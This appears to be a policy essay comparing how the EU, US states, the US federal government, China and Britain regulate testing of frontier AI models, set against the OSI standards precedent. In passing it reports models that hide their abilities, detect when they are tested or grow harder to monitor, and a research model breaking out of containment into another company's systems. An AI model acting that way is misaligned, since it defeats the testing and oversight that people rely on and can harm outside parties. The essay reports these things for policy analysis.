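Inspect, a free toolkit that AISI released in 2024, may be the closest thing in AI testing to TCP/IP. A tester supplies the tasks, the tools the model may use and a way to score the answers, and Inspect runs them on almost any model. Like the early TCP/IP software, it was publicly funded and it worked. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known outside evaluators, have both adopted it, so each can more easily run the other's tests. In June 2026 AISI began releasing more of the software behind its own evaluations.

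Evaluators share Inspect as a tool, but it does not give them a shared evaluation protocol because it leaves the important choices to its users. One laboratory can use Inspect to test a model with a single attempt and no tools, while another can use it to give the model fifty attempts and a web browser. It is less clear how much the large developers rely on Inspect when they decide whether to release a model, since they have their own testing systems.

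Outside testing is common among the leading companies, but it takes different forms. AISI tests leading models before and after release, according to the British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, and it had studied more than 30 systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Anthropic's outside reviewers read the company's Risk Report, without most of the redactions, and publish their opinion of its reasoning. This can embarrass Anthropic, but the reviewers cannot stop a release. They are not allowed to have a financial interest in the company, and since April 2026 its trust has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers. The policy requires a review only when a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out a lot, though the trust can also ask for one.

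OpenAI and Anthropic both publish a system card with each major model. These cards are informative, but each company chooses which results to include and which test setup to use. A score of 60 percent in one card and 80 percent in another doesn't necessarily mean that the second model is more capable, even if both companies used the same tasks.

The leading developers all write a framework, test for some of the same dangers, publish results and give some outsiders access. A company that stopped doing these things would stand out, at least among the leaders. The thresholds, test procedures and consequences look similar but differ between companies, and each company can change its own within weeks. Because there is no single industry protocol, a government that mandated one particular test would be asking each developer to give up its own method or run the official test alongside it.

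## What governments now require of frontier AI developers

The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States require the largest developers to look for dangers in their models, write down how they do it and report serious incidents. They apply whoever the customer is, whereas GOSIP covered only what government agencies bought. No law in either place makes developers run one official test, and companies still make most of the technical choices. The US federal government has its own test, but it is secret and developers can decline to take it. China has set a passing mark for chatbots, mainly to control what they say.

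### The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems, such as a program that sorts job applications, and for general-purpose AI models, such as the language model that program runs on. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the rules for models to any company that puts one on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

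The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must also test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

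The Act requires developers to follow "standardised protocols" in these tests, but the field has hardly any, and no official European protocol exists. As of October 2026, the European Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament's research service keeps up to date.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026 but left these duties in place, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms.

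### The Code of Practice

In place of a standard, developers have a Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups. They finished some ten weeks after the deadline in the Act. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last of these is specific to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it agrees to a process that runs roughly as follows:

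1. The company writes a safety and security framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. For each new model, it identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.
3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
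4. It compares the results with limits it set in advance, and adds safeguards if the risk is too high.
5. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model.
6. It reports serious incidents afterwards. It has two days if critical infrastructure has been badly disrupted, five for a major security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

A developer with a safety framework of the kind described in the previous section was already doing much of this. The Code also lets each signatory set the most important threshold, which is how much risk is acceptable. Two signatories could therefore find the same danger in equally capable models, make opposite decisions about release, and both comply with the Code.

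It is more demanding about how to test. Developers must try to bring out a model's full abilities, with at least as much effort as a real attacker might make, and must guard against models that hide what they can do. If adapted software raised a model's score on a hacking test as much as it raised GPT-6 Astra's on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, a signatory would struggle to justify reporting only the score without it. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

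Other parts of the Code are too vague to follow without further guidance. One commitment requires companies to decide who oversees risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who checks that it is done properly. In October 2026, fifteen months after the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal study of this commitment alone, with a checklist.

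Signing the code of practice is voluntary. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed*, for the news service MLex, that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But they do not get the legal protection that comes with an official European standard.

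Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign the Code (Kroet, 2025). The European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of the best Chinese models, are not on the list either. The Code therefore covers most of the leading developers, but several companies that release models anyone can download and modify have not signed it.

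### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not fine a developer for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the source code. It can then order the company to add safeguards, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving it a false or incomplete answer.

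The Commission has started by requesting information, and by November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

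Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders, asking that the EU be able to check information such as evaluation results and the computing power used in training. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The Act already gives the Commission the right to do much of this checking, but it may not have enough expert staff. The queue for validating encryption modules in the United States shows how much staffing can matter.

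### Harmonised standards for high-risk systems

The AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems apply to particular uses of AI, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, assessing credit and assisting in surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. A frontier developer has to follow them only if it sells a system for one of these uses, though many of its customers may have to. The official standards that these rules depend on are late.

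The Act sets out its requirements in general terms, for example that people must be able to oversee the system effectively. A harmonised standard is supposed to turn these into specifications that an engineer can build to and an auditor can check. The Commission requests the standard, and two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write it through a joint committee of experts. The Commission then reviews the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. A company can choose not to follow the standard, but it must then prove in some other way that it complies.

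The European Commission has limited control over the drafting. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its staff were registered as observers on the joint committee. They advise on the law and can warn that a draft is likely to fail the final review, but they have no vote and do not write the text.

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still unfinished. It took almost three and a half years from the request, not much longer than the three years that NTIA gives as typical for international bodies. The original deadline of under two years was probably never realistic, especially as the Act was still under negotiation when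 the Commission made the request.

The delay forced a change in the law. Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards as one reason why complying had become a heavier burden than expected. Late preparations by national authorities were another. The new dates are:

| Type of high-risk system | Old date | New date | Extra time |
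|---|---|---|---|
| Used for a purpose the Act lists, such as hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Built into a product that already has EU safety rules, such as a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines. Companies that had prepared on time had therefore spent money earlier than they needed to, and the others lost nothing by waiting.

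The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only delayed its requirements, which were excessive to begin with, and has not fixed them. Even someone who likes the requirements could agree that the delay only gains time. If the remaining standards are not ready by late 2027, the EU will have to choose again between another delay and a law that companies do not know how to follow. In 1990 the US government faced a similar choice with OSI and let its mandate take effect although few OSI products were on sale.

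The rules for general-purpose models kept their original date, probably in part because the Code of Practice took less than ten months to write. The Code did not need a formal vote by national standards bodies, and developers had already published safety frameworks that it could build on.

### What the Ombudswoman asked for

Standards like these involve political choices as well as technical ones. If a program for sorting job applications wrongly rejects more women than men, a standard may have to specify how large a gap is tolerable, or at least how to measure it. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and outsiders cannot easily see who makes such decisions.

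Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the public to know which organisations the experts involved worked for, whom the consultants among them represented, and what the committee discussed. The group had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission had answered that it held no documents showing them.

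On 25 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviewed the substance of their work before approving it. But she thought that rules with this much legal importance should be written more openly. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She encouraged the Commission to use whatever means it had to make the standards bodies more transparent, and added a series of suggestions, which the Commission does not have to follow.

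The Hydrolevel scandal, in which members of the American boiler committee helped damage one member's competitor, is a good argument for her position. Publishing the names and employers of committee members would make that kind of abuse easier to spot, though it would not prevent it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is closer to what developers were already doing. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million.

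Such a company must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, what thresholds it uses, what safeguards it applies and how it protects its models from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The company must follow its framework and review it every year. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outsiders were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

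The state does not write the tests or set the thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment, explains the reasoning. AI changes so quickly that rules made now may be the wrong ones, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. The law therefore lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and allows public bodies to check their claims. This information should help legislators write better rules later. The report is favorable to this approach but says California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity and get enough information about serious incidents.

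SB 53's provisions for checking compliance are weaker than its requirements. Companies must describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law does not require an independent audit. It protects employees who report dangers, and their reports may turn out to be the state's best source of information. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation.

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could save $5 million by skipping tests it had promised to run. Skipping them would still be profitable after a single $1 million penalty, even if the state were certain to find out. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million, so running the tests would make financial sense if the chance of a maximum fine were above about 0.8 percent. This example ignores lawsuits and bad publicity, which might cost the company more than either fine.

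SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because breaking a promise that is still in force is illegal. A company may rewrite its framework at any time, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days if the change is substantial. Under this law, Anthropic could therefore still have dropped its commitment to pause, as it did in February 2026.

Vague promises are also hard for the attorney general to enforce, because the company that writes them is the first to interpret them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that its own framework required for models highly capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act on its own over long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

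SB 53 has inspired similar measures in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If these laws stay similar enough that one framework can satisfy them all, they could bring a compatibility benefit, as the boiler code did.

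### The federal government's secret test

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, directing national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases it to its first outside users, a group of "trusted partners" that includes companies running critical infrastructure.

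For example, suppose a developer plans to give its new model to selected power companies on 1 July. If the model is covered, the government could ask for access from 1 June. Government experts might learn what kinds of attack the model makes easier, and the power companies could then use the model to repair their systems before the public gets it.

Developers can refuse without penalty. The order rules out compulsory licensing or approval, according to *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests* (Mills, 2026). But leading developers already give some outsiders early access, and refusing the country's own security agencies could look bad, especially for a company that hopes to sell to them.

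The administration finished the testing framework by its deadline at the start of August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). An official confirmed this to CBS News but gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The framework was still unpublished in September. On 9 October, Mingyan Liu wrote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that there was still no public definition of a covered model and no government criteria for choosing trusted partners.

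There are good reasons to keep a test of hacking ability secret, since published tasks could end up in training data and might give attackers ideas. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the test is any good. Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA had a similar double role with the Orange Book, but it published those criteria, so companies could at least argue with its evaluators about what the criteria meant.

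### Australia, China and Britain

Australia may go further than the EU in one respect. Mills reports that a proposed law would require frontier developers operating there to allow independent evaluations of their models and to notify the government quickly of incidents. Parliament had not passed it by November 2026, and the government had not said which evaluation methods it would accept.

China already has compulsory technical standards for AI. Since September 2025, one national standard has specified how to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Companies that offer chatbots to the public must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Under a 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test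 questions for the assessment, and when testers draw 1,000 of them at random, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

This is much closer to a mandated evaluation protocol than anything in the EU or California. But much of it concerns political content, discrimination and other unlawful material, so a model could pass easily and still be very good at hacking. Companies also write their own question banks within the official categories, which gives them some room to make the test easier.

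Britain has no equivalent law, and developers give its AI Security Institute access to their models voluntarily. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", in which governments would agree on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI bill.

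### What developers have changed so far

The clearest effects are in developers' written policies. The Code of Practice requires every signatory to assess manipulation, which probably explains why OpenAI covers it in its compliance document but not in its main framework. Anthropic's main policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the compliance framework that the company published in December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect, includes them.

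The laws seem to have made both companies write about dangers that their own policies left out. That is more than compliance on paper if the companies also test for those dangers and act on the results. Anthropic was already testing its models' hacking skills, so the law may have changed its documents more than its testing.

OpenAI's second pause in training began seven weeks after the Commission gained its new powers, but the timing is weak evidence that the AI Act caused it. Both of the company's pauses followed containment failures, which would have been good reasons to stop without any law. The companies' answers to the Commission could provide better evidence of the Act's effect, because the Commission asked them directly what they had changed.

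By December 2026 the Commission had held its full powers over these models for only four months, and California's law had been in effect for eleven.

| Regime | Who must comply | Main duties | Who writes the technical content | How authorities check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk | Developers that put such a model on the EU market | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, protect the model | Independent experts wrote the Code; companies set their own risk limits | Reports, information requests, evaluations by the Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market |
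| EU, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Mainly companies that sell or use AI for the listed purposes | Meet requirements on data, oversight, accuracy and quality management | CEN and CENELEC, subject to the Commission's review | Self-assessment or an outside body, then market inspectors | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million for most breaches; removal from the market |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Each company | Company reports, whistleblowers, the attorney general | $1 million per violation |
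| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California, with incident reports in 72 hours | Each company | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US, Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; developers may take part | Give the government access for up to 30 days | National security agencies, in secret | A classified cyber benchmark | None |
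| China | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Label AI content, pass a security assessment, register | Government standards committees | Review at registration | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| Australia, proposed | Frontier developers operating there | Allow independent evaluations, report incidents | Undecided | Independent evaluators | Depends on the final law |

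## Does the OSI argument apply to AI safety standards?

Most of the AI laws now in force leave the tests and thresholds to the developers. Anyone who wants governments to specify more of them has to answer the argument from OSI, which in full runs like this:

1. Official standards for AI will arrive later than developers' own practice.
2. That practice will be entrenched by then.
3. Governments have only a weak lever over developers.
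4. Developers can comply on paper.
5. Mandated standards will therefore not shape what developers do.
6. Some people add that this would be no loss, because industry practice serves the same purpose.

All six steps of the argument were more or less true for OSI, including the last, since TCP/IP did connect the agencies' computers. AI safety standards differ from OSI at several of these steps.

### Will official standards be late?

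Formal AI safety standards will be slow. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), the main international committee on AI standards, run jointly by ISO and the IEC, has to wait for its members to propose work, and such committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner. By 2024 the committee had dealt mainly with terminology and had begun work on risk management. Europe's first harmonised standard for AI took almost three and a half years. The US government has also been slow on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as booking travel or fixing software. Companies had been connecting agents to other software through a common protocol since 2024, but in October 2026 NIST was still setting out principles for how agents should identify themselves, in the second post of a blog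 series (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*).

Legislators also have trouble keeping up with AI. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) argues for governing AI through private standards and gives two examples. European officials spent more than a year on a draft AI Act that assumed each system would have a single use, then had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared. In California, a 2024 bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched leading Western ones with much less computing. Commentators said the bill's threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect, but California later used the same threshold in SB 53.

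A government does not have to wait for a formal standard. The EU's Code of Practice took less than ten months. Being late also does less harm to a safety standard than to a network protocol, which has to win users away from what they already use. A late safety standard can copy the best existing practice and require it of everyone else. American engineers published their boiler code in 1914, after decades of boiler explosions.

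Standards can also come too early. Mueller and Yoo think OSI's did, because its committees tried to plan a network before anyone knew what would work. They warn that a premature safety standard might give only an illusion of safety. *Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) draws nearly the opposite lesson from the telegraph. In 1865, delegates from twenty nations agreed on common rules while the network was still growing, which spared them from having to reconcile incompatible systems later.

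The two lessons are hard to reconcile, but the two cases differ in timing. Telegraph lines had been working for about twenty years by 1865, whereas much of OSI existed only on paper when its committees standardised it. The best time to standardise is probably after something works and before everyone has built their own version. Incident reports have reached that point. Tests for dangerous abilities may not have, since testers still disagree about how to get a model to show what it can do.

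### Is developers' practice entrenched?

A company that left TCP/IP for OSI lost contact with everyone still using TCP/IP, but a developer that runs a government's hacking test loses no customers and can keep running its own tests. Suppose its own tests cost $10 million for each model and the official test adds $4 million. The developer pays $14 million however many other developers run the official test, so it has no reason to wait for them to adopt it first.

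Running both is also more useful than it was with OSI. An agency gained nothing by buying OSI software and leaving it off, but a developer that runs an official test properly produces a result regulators can read, even if its managers think their own tests are better.

Shared tools and habits do make some changes harder. Several evaluators use Inspect, the British government's free testing toolkit, and their staff already know it. They would need more time to adopt a test that did not run on it, and developers could no longer compare new results with those of their older models. These are switching costs, which a government can reduce by building its test on the tools people already use. The only real network effect in safety testing is the comparability of scores, and it would help a mandated test because no private test has yet become the common choice.

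Developers also don't seem very attached to their methods. Anthropic had issued eight versions of its safety policy by May 2026, and OpenAI changed its procedures within weeks of a containment failure. A rule is more likely to fail because practice changes than because developers refuse to change. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, note that in less than a year ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, the ability to read images and a connection to an image generator. An audit standard written for the first version would have missed most of what mattered in the later one. They expect that a standard written today will probably be inadequate within a year.

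Something similar happened to the INSPIRE Directive, a 2007 European law meant to make countries' environmental data compatible, even though it had no equivalent of TCP/IP to compete with. Faveri and colleagues explain that it was designed for fixed datasets, and that its specifications then clashed with sensors that report continuously. The Netherlands had to build costly software to bridge its air-quality systems.

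Today's laws could still make the second premise true, because they build on frameworks that the companies write. In ten years, lawyers, auditors and compliance staff may have organised their work around these frameworks. An official standard introduced then would have to displace frameworks that are much more settled than they are now.

### How strong is the government's lever?

GOSIP set requirements for the networks that government agencies bought, while the EU's AI Act sets conditions for selling in the EU at all. Suppose a hypothetical developer has $20 billion in annual sales, including $1 billion to US government agencies and $4 billion in the EU, and 40 percent of any sale is profit. A new safeguard would cost it $600 million a year. The developer would lose $400 million in annual profit by giving up the agency sales, which is less than the safeguard would cost, but $1.6 billion by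 giving up the EU sales.

- If the agencies refuse to buy a model without the safeguard, the company stands to lose $400 million in profit, so it gives up the contracts.
- If the EU bars sales of a model without it, the company stands to lose $1.6 billion, so it pays for the safeguard.

Under the purchasing rule, the company might also add the safeguard only to the version it sells to the government. That would be enough for a printer, but it would do little to prevent a biological attack, because an attacker would use the public version.

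A developer can't easily escape a condition of sale by moving abroad, because the condition depends on where its customers are. It would have to give up the market, which a company might do in a small country but would hesitate to do in the EU or the United States. Moving works better against rules on training and internal use, which a government can enforce only where it can reach the company's computers or staff. This gap is serious because both of the containment failures that led OpenAI to pause training in 2026 involved research models it had not released. Still, moving data centres and hundreds of researchers is expensive, and some threats to leave are probably bluffs.

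Downloadable models are a harder problem. An authority can fine the company that released one, but it can't recall the copies.

The small number of developers helps the government in some ways. In June 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A few dozen inspectors could get to know four companies well, whereas NIST could not monitor the networks of every federal agency. But large companies can outbid the government for the staff it needs. Mueller and Yoo cite salaries of up to $800,000 for researchers who have just finished a doctorate. The list of four also leaves out Meta and every Chinese developer.

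Governments may choose not to use the power they have. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the House draft would stop states from regulating AI development for three years, and that a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). If Congress overrode the state laws and then weakened the federal duties, American regulators would have less power than they have now.

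So the third premise is wrong about how a large market can affect the companies that sell there, though it may turn out to be right about what politicians are willing to do.

### Can developers comply on paper?

This premise has the most evidence. Under current laws, developers set most of their own limits and run most of the tests themselves, on models that increasingly detect when they are being tested.

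Manheim and colleagues worry that audits of AI will become "safety washing". They argue that writing more audit standards is harmful, because the standards multiply, contradict each other and go out of date. A developer could then pick one it already meets. They propose a permanent, independent board that would keep revising the audit methods, and auditors who would examine how a company collects data, trains models, manages its staff and monitors a model after release.

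They take their examples from older industries. Financial auditors see a company's internal records without publishing its secrets. The US drug regulator inspects manufacturers and publishes what it finds. Aviation regulators ask employees how seriously their employer takes safety. A company can't satisfy checks like these as easily with a well-written document. A financial auditor can pick an invoice and ask for the matching bank record, and an AI auditor could similarly pick a result from a safety report and ask for the logs of the test.

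Auditing can turn into paperwork too, as the evaluators of secure computers discovered. Companies can coach employees before a safety culture survey, and a company with excellent procedures can still build a dangerous model. The case for a board also rests mostly on analogies with industries whose products change more slowly than AI. But the proposal addresses the right weakness, because it would give outsiders access to evidence the company had not prepared for them.

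There is little evidence yet on how far developers comply with the new laws in practice and not just in their documents, although fines for false answers and protection for whistleblowers discourage outright lies about compliance.

### Does the conclusion follow?

A mandate will fail if developers can easily comply on paper, even when the standard is early and the penalties are large, but a late standard can still work if outsiders can check what developers actually do. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the fourth premise, for which OSI is a poor precedent.

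Agencies left their OSI software off because hardly anyone else was using OSI, and many would have switched it on if enough others had. But a developer that skips a safety test saves the same money no matter how many other companies run theirs, so wider adoption does not remove the incentive to skip it. The remedy is inspection, and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests is a closer precedent than OSI.

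The conclusion also treats developers as a single group. Standards more often spread good practice from the leaders to everyone else than change what the leaders do. A rule requiring the testing Anthropic and OpenAI already do would change little at either company. It could still succeed by changing practice substantially at xAI or Mistral, which sell in the EU and got failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index.

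### Would it matter if the mandates lost?

The people who chose TCP/IP also benefited from it, but the people who decide how much to test an AI system are often not the ones who would be hurt by too little testing.

Suppose extra testing would cost a developer $10 million and reduce by one in a thousand the chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The testing prevents $50 million of harm on average, so it is worth doing. But if the company would go bankrupt after losing $5 billion, the testing saves its owners only $5 million on average, and they would do better to skip it. A company can care about more than its owners' money, and many AI researchers do, but competitors who care less will put it under pressure. Anthropic gave this pressure as a reason for dropping its commitment to pause.

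Mueller and Yoo reply that existing law already gives companies reasons to be careful. A bank that uses AI to assess loans must still obey the laws against discrimination, and someone injured by a carelessly built system can sue. A court may treat compliance with a respected private standard as evidence that the company took reasonable care. These incentives work best when harm is limited and easy to trace, and badly when victims can't tell which model helped an attacker or when the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

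Industry practice comes closest to serving the public when an accident would also hurt the developer. OpenAI had its own reasons to fix its containment after a research model broke into another company's systems. The company has less at stake when a customer misuses a model without being caught. The sixth premise is therefore the weakest, although it is partly true for containment and for protecting models from theft.

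### Private standards or public ones

Mueller and Yoo mainly argue that competition selects better standards than officials do. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi, which was faster and had a longer range, took that role. Standards bodies compete as well. When Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, found the internet's engineers too slow, he and others set up a separate group to standardise the web. Mueller and Yoo do not claim that private standards are perfect. They compare them with regulation as it really works, and warn against rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal.

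Both examples are compatibility standards, and their users had their own reasons to pick the better one. Mueller and Yoo concede that some AI standards, such as those that reduce bias, will impose costs on companies without any immediate benefit to them. They expect lawsuits, public anger and the threat of regulation to make companies adopt these standards anyway.

They illustrate the second with a hypothetical case in which companies leave a demanding standards body for a lenient one, while academics and campaigners stay behind and write a stricter standard. Anyone who adopts the lenient version then risks a backlash. But when Anthropic weakened its policy in February 2026, many close observers criticised the change, and the company did not restore the commitment.

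The threat of regulation is a stronger argument, but the threat works only if a government could carry it out. Private standards for costly safeguards therefore depend on the government power they are supposed to make unnecessary. Mueller and Yoo partly accept this, since they want governments to enforce companies' promises, police unfair conduct in standards bodies and stay ready to step in.

Manheim and colleagues agree that fixed rules go out of date, but they disagree about what should replace them because they think companies often ignore voluntary self-audits. Faveri and colleagues also want verification instead of trust. They note that Britain cut Germany's telegraph cables in the First World War, after the system had depended on goodwill for decades.

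Both camps could accept a system like the one for American accounting standards. A private board writes the standards, the securities regulator requires listed companies to follow them, and independent auditors check the accounts. Experts can update the technical content without a new law, and listed companies can't opt out of rules they find inconvenient. Accounting scandals show that this arrangement can still fail.

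Existing bodies would need to change before they could play this role for AI. Mueller and Yoo criticise ISO and the IEC because experts and campaigners can take part only through national organisations, and because the main standard for managing AI costs 199 Swiss francs. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* suggests that different groups of countries set different standards. Allies with similar attitudes to risk could agree on safety thresholds, the United States and China might manage a standard for responding to incidents, and a global body would suit technical interfaces. That seems sensible, because safety thresholds depend much more than technical interfaces on judgments about acceptable danger.

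The central disagreement is whether companies will voluntarily accept an expensive safeguard. Mueller and Yoo's case would be stronger if most leading developers adopted a costly private standard and kept to it after a competitor refused.

### A protocol for connecting AI agents

An AI agent is more useful if it can reach a company's files, calendar and payment system. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared way to make these connections. Google then released the A2A protocol, and in the summer of 2026 people at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face published another for finding the services an agent might use. IBM, Cisco and OpenAI have backed others. Branscombe (2026), in *The protocol proliferation problem*, quotes an analyst who calls this a "land grab", and points out that whoever controls how agents find services can influence which services they find. Flanagan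 (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, looked at two of the internet's standards bodies and found less duplication than she expected, so some apparent rivals may be doing different jobs.

Protocols that connect AI agents to services, such as MCP, are the case most like OSI. An agent that uses MCP can reach any service that supports it, so each new service makes the protocol more valuable. If a government ordered its agencies to use a different protocol, they could install it alongside MCP but might find few outside services that support it.

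The protocols also change quickly. MCP began as a way for one application to communicate with software on the same computer over a connection that stayed open. Jaiswal's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) explains that the July 2026 version was designed to remove these continuous sessions so that large companies can spread requests across many servers. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* calls the new version a break with the earlier standard. A mandate that named the version in use that spring would have been out of date by August.

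The OSI outcome is therefore most likely if a government picks a protocol that the market has not adopted. The US government shows no sign of doing so. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, promises support for industry-led standards and open-source protocols. If a government instead mandated a protocol that the market had already adopted, agencies would comply, but the mandate would change little.

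This prediction would be wrong if a government mandated an unpopular protocol and, three years later, that protocol carried most of the traffic between agencies' agents and outside services, even though the agencies were free to use another.

### A content-labelling format

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, writes technical standards for certifying where a picture, video or recording came from. Its format attaches a signed record to the file, and other software can read that record. China already requires labels on AI-generated content.

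A labelling format is partly a compatibility standard, because a label is useful only if other companies' software can read it. A mandate could help by requiring companies that make image generators to add labels and websites to display them, since each group has little reason to start before the other does. A few large companies account for much of the market on each side. If the law named a format that many of them already supported, that format would probably spread as USB-C did.

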